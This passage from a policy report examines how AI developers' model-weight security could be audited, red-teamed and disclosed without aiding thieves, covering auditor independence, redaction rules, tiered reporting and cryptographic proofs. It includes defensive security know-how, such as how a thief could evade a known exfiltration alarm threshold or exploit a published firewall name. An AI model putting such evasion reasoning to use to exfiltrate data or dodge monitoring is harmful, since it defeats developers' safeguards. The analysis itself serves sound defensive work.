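| AAL-4 | Continuous | Independent teams, probably with government involvement | Entirely new ways to evade inspection | Several million dollars a year |

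They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

An AAL describes confidence in an audit's conclusion, whereas a RAND security level describes the strength of the defences. An AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a developer's weights are poorly protected. A claim about weight security therefore needs to state both levels, for example "SL3, with AAL-2 assurance".

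An AAL-1 audit, which focuses on one AI system, would support such a claim only weakly. Brundage and colleagues point out that a company may protect its public product well while leaving weight storage or internal code more exposed. At AAL-2, auditors can detect basic failures of security controls, but they assume that the areas they sample are typical. If one of a developer's 20 clusters holds an unprotected copy of the weights, auditors who inspect five clusters at random have a 75 percent chance of missing it. At AAL-3, they can examine any system they choose, which should make stray copies much easier to find.

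The methods Brundage and colleagues list for each level mostly concern model behaviour. For attacks on infrastructure, they suggest drawing on the existing penetration-testing industry. They want the lead auditor to see the penetration testers' findings even if the developer hired the testers separately. Otherwise, an auditor could approve a developer's security without knowing that a red team had reached the model weights a month earlier. They also say auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason. A red team could likewise treat the security of any server it isn't allowed to test as unproven.

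### Auditors who depend on their clients

An auditor may go easy on a client that can replace it. Suppose a developer pays an audit firm $1 million a year, and the firm hopes to keep the work for another four years. If the firm thinks a harsh report has a 30 percent chance of ending the relationship, it expects the report to cost it $1.2 million in future fees. A rule that fees can't depend on the result doesn't remove this pressure, because the developer can still hire a different firm next year.

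In financial auditing, regulators often treat a client that supplies more than 10 or 15 percent of an audit firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence. AI auditors could find these limits hard to meet. If one specialist firm audited six leading developers for equal fees and had no other clients, each developer would supply about 17 percent of its income. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the threshold for AI may have to be higher, or that audit firms could take on other work.

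To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods before people move between audit firms and the companies they audit, and strict limits on selling consultancy to audit clients. Lead auditors should hold no direct shares in the company. These rules are hard to apply in a small field where many experts have worked for a developer and still own shares in it. One compromise is to let a recent employee do a narrow technical task under a lead auditor who has no such ties.

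They also propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US created after the Enron scandal. It would inspect the auditors' work and could withdraw their accreditation. Such a body seems at least as useful for red teams, because a clean report can result from either a weak team or a strong defence. An inspector who read the testers' log could see how many attack routes they had tried.

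Brundage and colleagues call for progress on alternative payment models by the end of 2026. One option is a levy. Developers would pay into a fund that a regulator would use to hire red teams and assign them at random. Developers then couldn't reward a team for finding nothing, and large ones could afford the $1 million cost of an exercise at the top of RAND's OC3 budget. The main drawback is that a developer would have to open its most sensitive systems to people it didn't choose, so it should be able to object to a particular team for a stated reason, such as work for a rival.

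### Candidates for testing AI developers

No existing body is well suited to all five jobs. The ratings in the table are rough judgements.

| Candidate | Skill at breaking in | Security clearance | Independence | Capacity | Does its mandate cover infrastructure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private red teams | High, up to about OC3 | Varies | Weak if the developer hires them | Largest | Yes, if the contract says so |
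| Auditors under Illinois law | Not required | Not required | Moderate | Small at first | Only the practices a developer has promised |
| CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute | Some, mostly with models | Possible | Fairly strong | Limited | Mainly models |
| Intelligence agencies | Highest | Yes | Strong, but with interests of their own | Few teams, many other duties | Only if a government assigns them the task |
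| Embedded evaluators | Depends on the people | Depends on the people | Depends on who pays and selects them | A few people per company | Uncertain |

Private firms already do most of this work, and there are enough of them for a regulator to rotate teams. To test SL4 claims, these firms would need a government's help to imitate the attacker.

The auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 could check that a developer carried out the red-team exercises it had promised. But they would judge those exercises poorly unless they hired people who had run similar attacks.

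The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, which writes the US government's security baselines. The UK AI Security Institute belongs to the UK's science and technology department. Both have tested models and their safeguards, largely through voluntary agreements with developers, and neither is a regulator that can order fixes. Their staff depend on a developer's cooperation, though not on its fees, and a developer that disliked their findings might offer less access next time.

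Nevo suggests that CAISI or the cybersecurity agency CISA run testbeds where people attack AI hardware, and that CAISI help set guidelines on access to sensitive AI assets. This would build the expertise needed to judge security tests well. But a testbed doesn't include any developer's real network, so CAISI would still need permission to examine a developer's own systems.

Intelligence agencies are the strongest attackers, and Nevo's plan would have them lead quarterly exercises. If six developers each faced four exercises a year, with 12 weeks of active attack each time, the agencies would need at least six full-time teams. They would probably have to choose a few systems or test single layers of defence. They also have an interest in hiding their best methods, and they may be customers of the developers they test. A government department that relies on a model may not want its maker to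 look insecure. Developers based abroad might refuse to give US agencies access.

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a company. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed them in an essay about controlling the pace of AI development. Anthropic committed to accepting them, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Evaluators who are there every week could notice things a visiting auditor would miss, such as an output cap that engineers switch off before deadlines. They could also become friendly with the staff they assess, so it would be wise to replace them every year or two.

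A pledge to admit evaluators doesn't necessarily give them access to infrastructure. They might spend all their time testing what models can do and never see where the company stores the weights. To assess security, they would need the right to read unredacted red-team reports, check the register of weight copies, and call for tests that the security team isn't told about. METR's attack on Anthropic's monitoring of AI agents is an encouraging precedent for letting outsiders test internal systems.

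For an SL3 claim, it would make sense for a regulator to define the attacker and assign a private red team, with a government institute as referee. The regulator would then decide whether the result was good enough and set deadlines for repairs, while embedded evaluators checked that the repairs lasted. At SL4 and above, intelligence agencies could advise on the adversary and attack individual layers. The referee's role would be the hardest to fill, because government institutes have more experience testing models than live networks. The institutes could start by borrowing test managers from the financial authorities that already oversee red-team tests of banks.

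## How can a developer prove protection without helping attackers?

A developer can publish which attackers it aims to stop, how hard testers tried to reach its model weights and whether they succeeded, without giving thieves much help. Exact settings, unfixed flaws and alarm thresholds are far more useful to thieves, so the developer should keep them confidential. The public then has to rely on a regulator or examiner who has seen these details.

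### What would a thief learn?

| Information | Example | Use to a thief | Widest sensible audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers considered | The developer aims to stop OC3 attackers | Low | The public |
| Control categories | Two people must approve each copy of the weights | Low | The public |
| Exact configuration | The make and version of each firewall | High | An examiner, and a regulator in part |
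| Open flaws | An old server still holds a checkpoint | Very high until repaired | An examiner, a regulator and the staff who repair it |
| Detection thresholds | An alarm goes off at 300 MB a day | High | An examiner |

Publishing control categories carries little risk because attackers can already read RAND's lists. Naming the attackers a developer defends against is slightly riskier. A developer that admits it can't stop leading states might encourage them to try, but those states can probably judge that for themselves.

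Publishing a developer's exact configuration saves a thief money. RAND describes attackers who identify software the target uses and then acquire a flaw in it. Secret flaws sell for between $10,000 and $2.5 million. Suppose a thief knows only that the developer uses one of four firewalls, and a flaw in each costs $500,000. A thief who buys the flaws one at a time will spend $1.25 million on average before getting the right one, which is more than the OC3 budget. If the developer publishes the firewall's name, the cost falls to $500,000. An OC4 operation has up to $10 million and could buy all four flaws, so hiding the name protects more against criminals than against states.

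Secrecy also does little to protect a developer from attacks on flaws that anyone can detect from outside. RAND cites data showing that automated scans find known vulnerabilities or other security issues on about 40 percent of websites. A developer with such a flaw needs to repair it quickly, because attackers can find it by scanning, even if the developer's report leaves it out.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

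In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army can replace a stolen key much faster than a whole cipher system. AI developers have a similar problem, since engineers who leave the company take some knowledge of its defences with them.

Many controls for protecting weights meet this standard. If hardware limits outgoing data to 5 percent of a model's size per year, a thief who has read the specification still can't exceed the limit. RAND also suggests adding a secret prefix to each user's prompt to reduce an attacker's control over the model's output. The prefix works like a key, because the developer changes it occasionally and whenever someone reveals it.

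Decoys don't fit the principle as well. A developer can safely announce that it uses fake weight files, but a thief who knows how it names and stores them could avoid them all.

Alarm thresholds are another exception, though randomness can help. Suppose an alarm goes off when an account sends more than 300 MB in a day. A thief who knows this can send just under 300 MB every day and take 100 GB in about 11 months. If software instead picks a new threshold each day, at random between 100 and 500 MB, a thief who sends 300 MB a day has a 50 percent chance of triggering the alarm each day and about a one in 1,000 chance of lasting ten days. To be safe, the thief has to stay below 100 MB a day, and the theft takes almost three years. The developer could publish the range, as long as it kept each day's threshold secret. However, there would be more false alarms on days when the threshold is low.

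RAND recommends that developers at SL4 treat information about at least the significant parts of their weight security as sensitive. Staff should store the documents securely and discuss the system only in places considered secure. Several monitoring systems should be hidden from most employees, including their code and documentation. This secrecy is compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle if the developer treats it as an extra obstacle and doesn't rely on it. To check that, the developer can give a red team the designs and source code, as RAND recommends from SL3. If the team still fails, the defences probably don't depend on keeping the design secret from attackers of similar skill.

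### Three tiers of disclosure

In a tiered system, the public reads a summary, a regulator receives a confidential report, and an examiner sees everything on site. Suppose testers find that a contractor's account can reach a backup of the weights through an old file-transfer tool. The public learns that the testers reached one of their goals and that the developer has fixed the flaw. The regulator also learns the cause, the deadline for the fix and whether other clusters had the same problem. The examiner sees the account, the tool and the logs, and can ask for the attack to be repeated.

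Brundage and colleagues propose a similar division for AI audits. Boards, executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full report, while outsiders would read a summarised or redacted version. To protect what auditors see, they suggest that auditors could work on the developer's premises or use monitored devices that the developer issues. Only part of the audit team might see the most sensitive material, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. In mergers, companies already use "clean teams", whose members read a rival's confidential data but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest.

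Brundage and colleagues also mention having different auditors examine different operations. A thief who compromised one auditor would then learn less. But each auditor might miss how small weaknesses combine across operations, so at least one lead examiner needs to see everything.

They also suggest having AI summarise information that is too sensitive to share. This could work for counting overdue updates across thousands of machines. It is riskier for judging which flaws matter, because the summary might omit an important one and the auditor couldn't tell. Auditors could reduce that risk by checking a random sample of the original records.

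On-site access is hardest to arrange at SL4, where RAND recommends a clear policy that third parties never get access to the weights or the protected environment around them. Examiners could instead tell the developer's staff which commands to run and watch the results themselves, but they would depend on the staff to carry out the commands honestly. They could also test the environment before the developer loads the weights, but they would miss any later changes.

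### Redaction rules in California and the EU

California law lets developers redact their published frameworks and transparency reports where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years. For example, a developer might write that it removed two paragraphs on alarm settings because they would help an intruder avoid detection.

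The redaction rule covers only what a developer removes from a document, so a developer that never writes down its alarm settings has nothing to redact or explain. The rule also doesn't require the developer to send the unredacted version to the state.

Large developers in California can confidentially submit summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The state's Office of Emergency Services must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. This channel wasn't designed for reports on weight security, and a red team's findings would often fall outside it. Reports of critical safety incidents are exempt from the state's public records law, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that the state may share them with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies.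 The state must consider the risks of disclosure, including risks to cybersecurity, but each recipient still has another copy that could be stolen.

Under Measure 10.2 of the European Commission's safety and security chapter, companies publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine their safeguards. The summary of a model report must still describe the safety and security measures at a high level. Unlike California's law, Measure 10.2 doesn't require companies to mark or justify what they removed.

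The AI Office receives the full model report, so its staff can check whether a company removed too much from the summary, and European readers depend on them to do so. Californians can see where text was removed, but there may be no official who has read the missing text. A better rule would require companies to mark redactions and let a regulator read the redacted text.

The chapter's exception for existing confidentiality obligations is another weak point. If a company's contract with a red team forbids sharing the findings with anyone, the AI Office might not receive them. Contracts should therefore expressly allow the company to share the findings with the AI Office.

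### Summaries used in other industries

Accountants and financial authorities already write documents that confirm an examination without publishing all its findings.

| Document | Intended readers | Contents | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | The company and others who understand the system | System description, auditor's opinion, tests of controls and their results | Possibly, subcontractors' controls |
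| SOC 3 report | Anyone | Auditor's opinion, system boundaries | Individual controls and tests |
| SOC for Cybersecurity report | Anyone | Description of the company's security programme, auditor's opinion | Tests and their results |
| DORA test attestation | The tested firm and financial authorities | Dates, scope, untested functions, type of testers | Findings |
| Public reports on US nuclear exercises | Anyone | Overall numbers of exercises and findings | Details of each plant's weaknesses |

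According to the US Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), SOC 2 reports are for readers who know the system, its risks and how its controls address them. Restricting who can read them is therefore partly a way to prevent misunderstanding. Linford & Company's *SOC 3 Reports* explains that a SOC 3 report is suitable for general use because it leaves out the detailed processes, controls and tests. The public can learn that an auditor found the controls effective, but not how the auditor tested them.

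A SOC for Cybersecurity report normally covers the whole organisation, including controls that other companies operate on its behalf, but a company may leave subcontractors' controls out of a SOC 2 report. If an AI developer rents a data centre, its public cybersecurity report might therefore cover the building's guards while its confidential SOC 2 report does not.

The European Commission's *Details of the attestation of the TLPT* (2025) requires the attestation for a threat-led test under DORA to identify, where relevant, any important functions that were in scope but that the testers didn't test. The attestation must also disclose whether the firm used internal testers. In the ECB's template, the authority lists the documents it examined before signing, such as the red team's report and the repair plan. Readers learn that the authority has checked this evidence, even though they can't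 read it themselves.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's public reports protect individual plants by combining their results. This works less well for a small industry. If one of 50 plants failed an exercise, an attacker who picked a plant at random would have a 2 percent chance of choosing it. If one of six AI developers failed, the chance would be 17 percent. Combined results also don't help a customer decide which developer to trust.

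### What technical proofs can show

Cryptography can reduce the need to trust examiners. For example, hardware attestation shows which software a machine is running. As the machine starts, it calculates a short fingerprint of each program it loads, and a chip signs the fingerprints with a built-in key. A regulator can then check, without seeing the code, whether the fingerprints match those of a version an examiner has approved.

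RAND recommends related technology at SL4, where a protected part of the chip would hold the key that decrypts the weights and would run only audited and signed code. In 2024, RAND warned that the versions available for AI chips didn't protect against physical attacks, so a thief who could tamper with the hardware might defeat them. Brundage and colleagues reserve hardware attestation for their highest audit level, which they considered infeasible in January 2026. At that level, auditors would also take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and red teams would attack the verification system itself.

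An early trial used similar hardware to let two organisations work together without exposing their data to each other. Brundage and colleagues report that the non-profit OpenMined tested its software with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using protected areas on Nvidia H100 chips. The trial involved only small systems that were not in production.

A cryptographic commitment proves that someone hasn't changed a document since a certain date. On the day the red team finishes its report *m*, the examiner picks a long random number *r* and publishes the fingerprint:

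*c* = H(*r*, *m*)

H is a public function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. If the examiner later reveals *r* and *m*, anyone can recalculate *c* and confirm that the report is the original. The random number stops a thief from guessing the result by calculating the fingerprints of "the testers reached the weights" and "the testers failed" and seeing which one matches.

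The examiner can also commit to each of 40 findings separately, then reveal the 35 that the developer has repaired and keep the other five secret. But a developer could commit to three reports and reveal only the best, so the examiner still needs to register every test in advance.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why. In one simple type, the developer answers a series of random challenges. If its claim is false, it has at most a 50 percent chance of answering each one correctly, so its chance of answering 40 in a row correctly is less than one in a trillion. A developer could, in principle, commit to the monthly data quotas of its 50 research accounts and prove that they add up to less than 5 GB without revealing any individual quota.

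The proof would cover only the numbers in the file, not what the network enforces. The developer would also need hardware attestation to show that the network equipment had loaded that file, and testers would still need to check that the quotas worked.

None of these methods can rule out an unknown flaw. A chip can correctly confirm that it is running approved software even if that software has a flaw that neither the developer nor the examiner has noticed. RAND cites research in which a median of five years passed between an exploit developer discovering a flaw and an outsider finding it too.

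### Does confidentiality hide weakness?

Secrecy can deceive the people who depend on a product. RAND gives the example of Crypto AG, an encryption machine maker secretly owned by the CIA and German intelligence. The agencies weakened the machines' encryption, and customers who trusted the company had no easy way to find out. An AI developer could likewise classify an embarrassing test result as sensitive and let the public believe that its weights were safe.

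Publishing everything would be a poor solution. Researchers can improve a published cipher by attacking it on their own computers, but they can't legally attack a developer's live network. Customers who read about a flaw in the developer's firewall can't repair it either. Publication makes sense for designs that several companies could use, such as hardware that limits outgoing data. The designer can publish the plans and invite attacks on a test unit, while each developer keeps its own installation confidential.

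The developer shouldn't have the final say on what to redact. An examiner or regulator could approve each redaction and set an expiry date, such as a year after the flaw is fixed. Once unredacted, old findings might still reveal a developer's habits, but they would also let outsiders check whether the original summary was honest.

Another objection is that confidential reports create new targets. The AI Office may eventually hold descriptions of every security measure at several leading developers, so a thief who broke into its systems could compare the developers and choose the easiest victim. RAND describes the theft of data from the US Office of Personnel Management as the largest breach of federal data in history. It also notes that third-party auditors may have access to internal networks, and an attacker could use that access to begin the next stage of an attack.

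The risk grows with the number of copies. If five organisations each hold a report and each has an independent 2 percent chance per year of having it stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year is almost 10 percent. Examiners can reduce this risk by reading sensitive material on site and taking away only their conclusions. Where a regulator needs its own copy, it should protect the copy as well as the developer does, because an SL4 developer gains little from keeping its documents in a secure room if an official stores them in an ordinary email account.

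### A specimen public statement

The following statement, for an invented developer, would give outsiders a reasonable amount of evidence:

> From March to May 2027, Example Security spent 360 person-days imitating an OC3 attacker. The examiner randomly chose 14 of our 20 clusters that hold model weights for the test. The testers had our source code and started with an employee's account. They reached one of three goals. They read a marker stored beside the weights, but did not move 1 GB of stand-in data out or raise the output cap without approval. The examiner rated ten findings as serious. We have repaired nine, and the examiner has confirmed the repairs.

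| Item | Value to readers | Use to a thief | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker imitated | Limits the claim to OC3 | Little | None |
| Scope | Shows that 30 percent of clusters went untested | A list would identify the untested ones | Publish only the number |
| Starting access | Shows how much help the testers had | Confirms that employees' accounts are useful, which thieves know | Leave out the employee's role |
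| Person-days | Shows how hard the testers tried | Little | None |
| Goals reached | Gives the main result | Shows that a route existed | Repair that route before publishing |
| Serious findings repaired | Shows whether the developer acts on results | Suggests that a flaw remains | Leave out its type and location |
| Date | Shows how old the evidence is | Could help predict the next test | Give only the months of past tests |
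| Examiner | Lets readers check competence and conflicts of interest | Identifies another possible source of the report | The examiner keeps no copy |

A developer can publish the number of person-days spent on a test without helping attackers, and the figure shows readers how much effort went into it. If the ten professionals in RAND's OC3 grade work for four months with 21 working days each, they spend 840 person-days. This test used about 43 percent of that. Without the figure, a reader couldn't tell this test from one in which two people worked for a week.

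The developer should give the names of the untested clusters to the regulator but not publish them. A thief who knows only that six of the 20 clusters went untested has a 30 percent chance of picking one of them at random. With the names, the thief could pick one every time. The examiner should test those six next.

The repair figure should include the number of findings as well as the share repaired. Repairing 90 percent leaves one finding open if there were ten, and ten if there were 100. The examiner should decide which findings are serious, since the developer could otherwise improve the figure by downgrading the ones it hasn't repaired.

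The timing of publication can also give away information. If the developer published statements only after finishing its repairs, a long silence would suggest to thieves that it still had a serious flaw. It could avoid this by always publishing six months after a test ends. If the testers reached a goal and the developer hadn't repaired the route they used by then, the regulator could approve a statement that omitted that result and marked the omission.

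The statement leaves out how long the defenders took to notice the testers. That detail would be useful to readers, but a thief who knew that detection usually took nine days would try to finish sooner. The developer should give the exact time to the regulator, and can tell the public whether the defenders stopped each attempt before the testers reached their goal.

A regulator could require every large developer to report the same eight items. Readers could then compare developers more easily, and a company that didn't want to disclose its testers' starting access would have to leave that item visibly blank.
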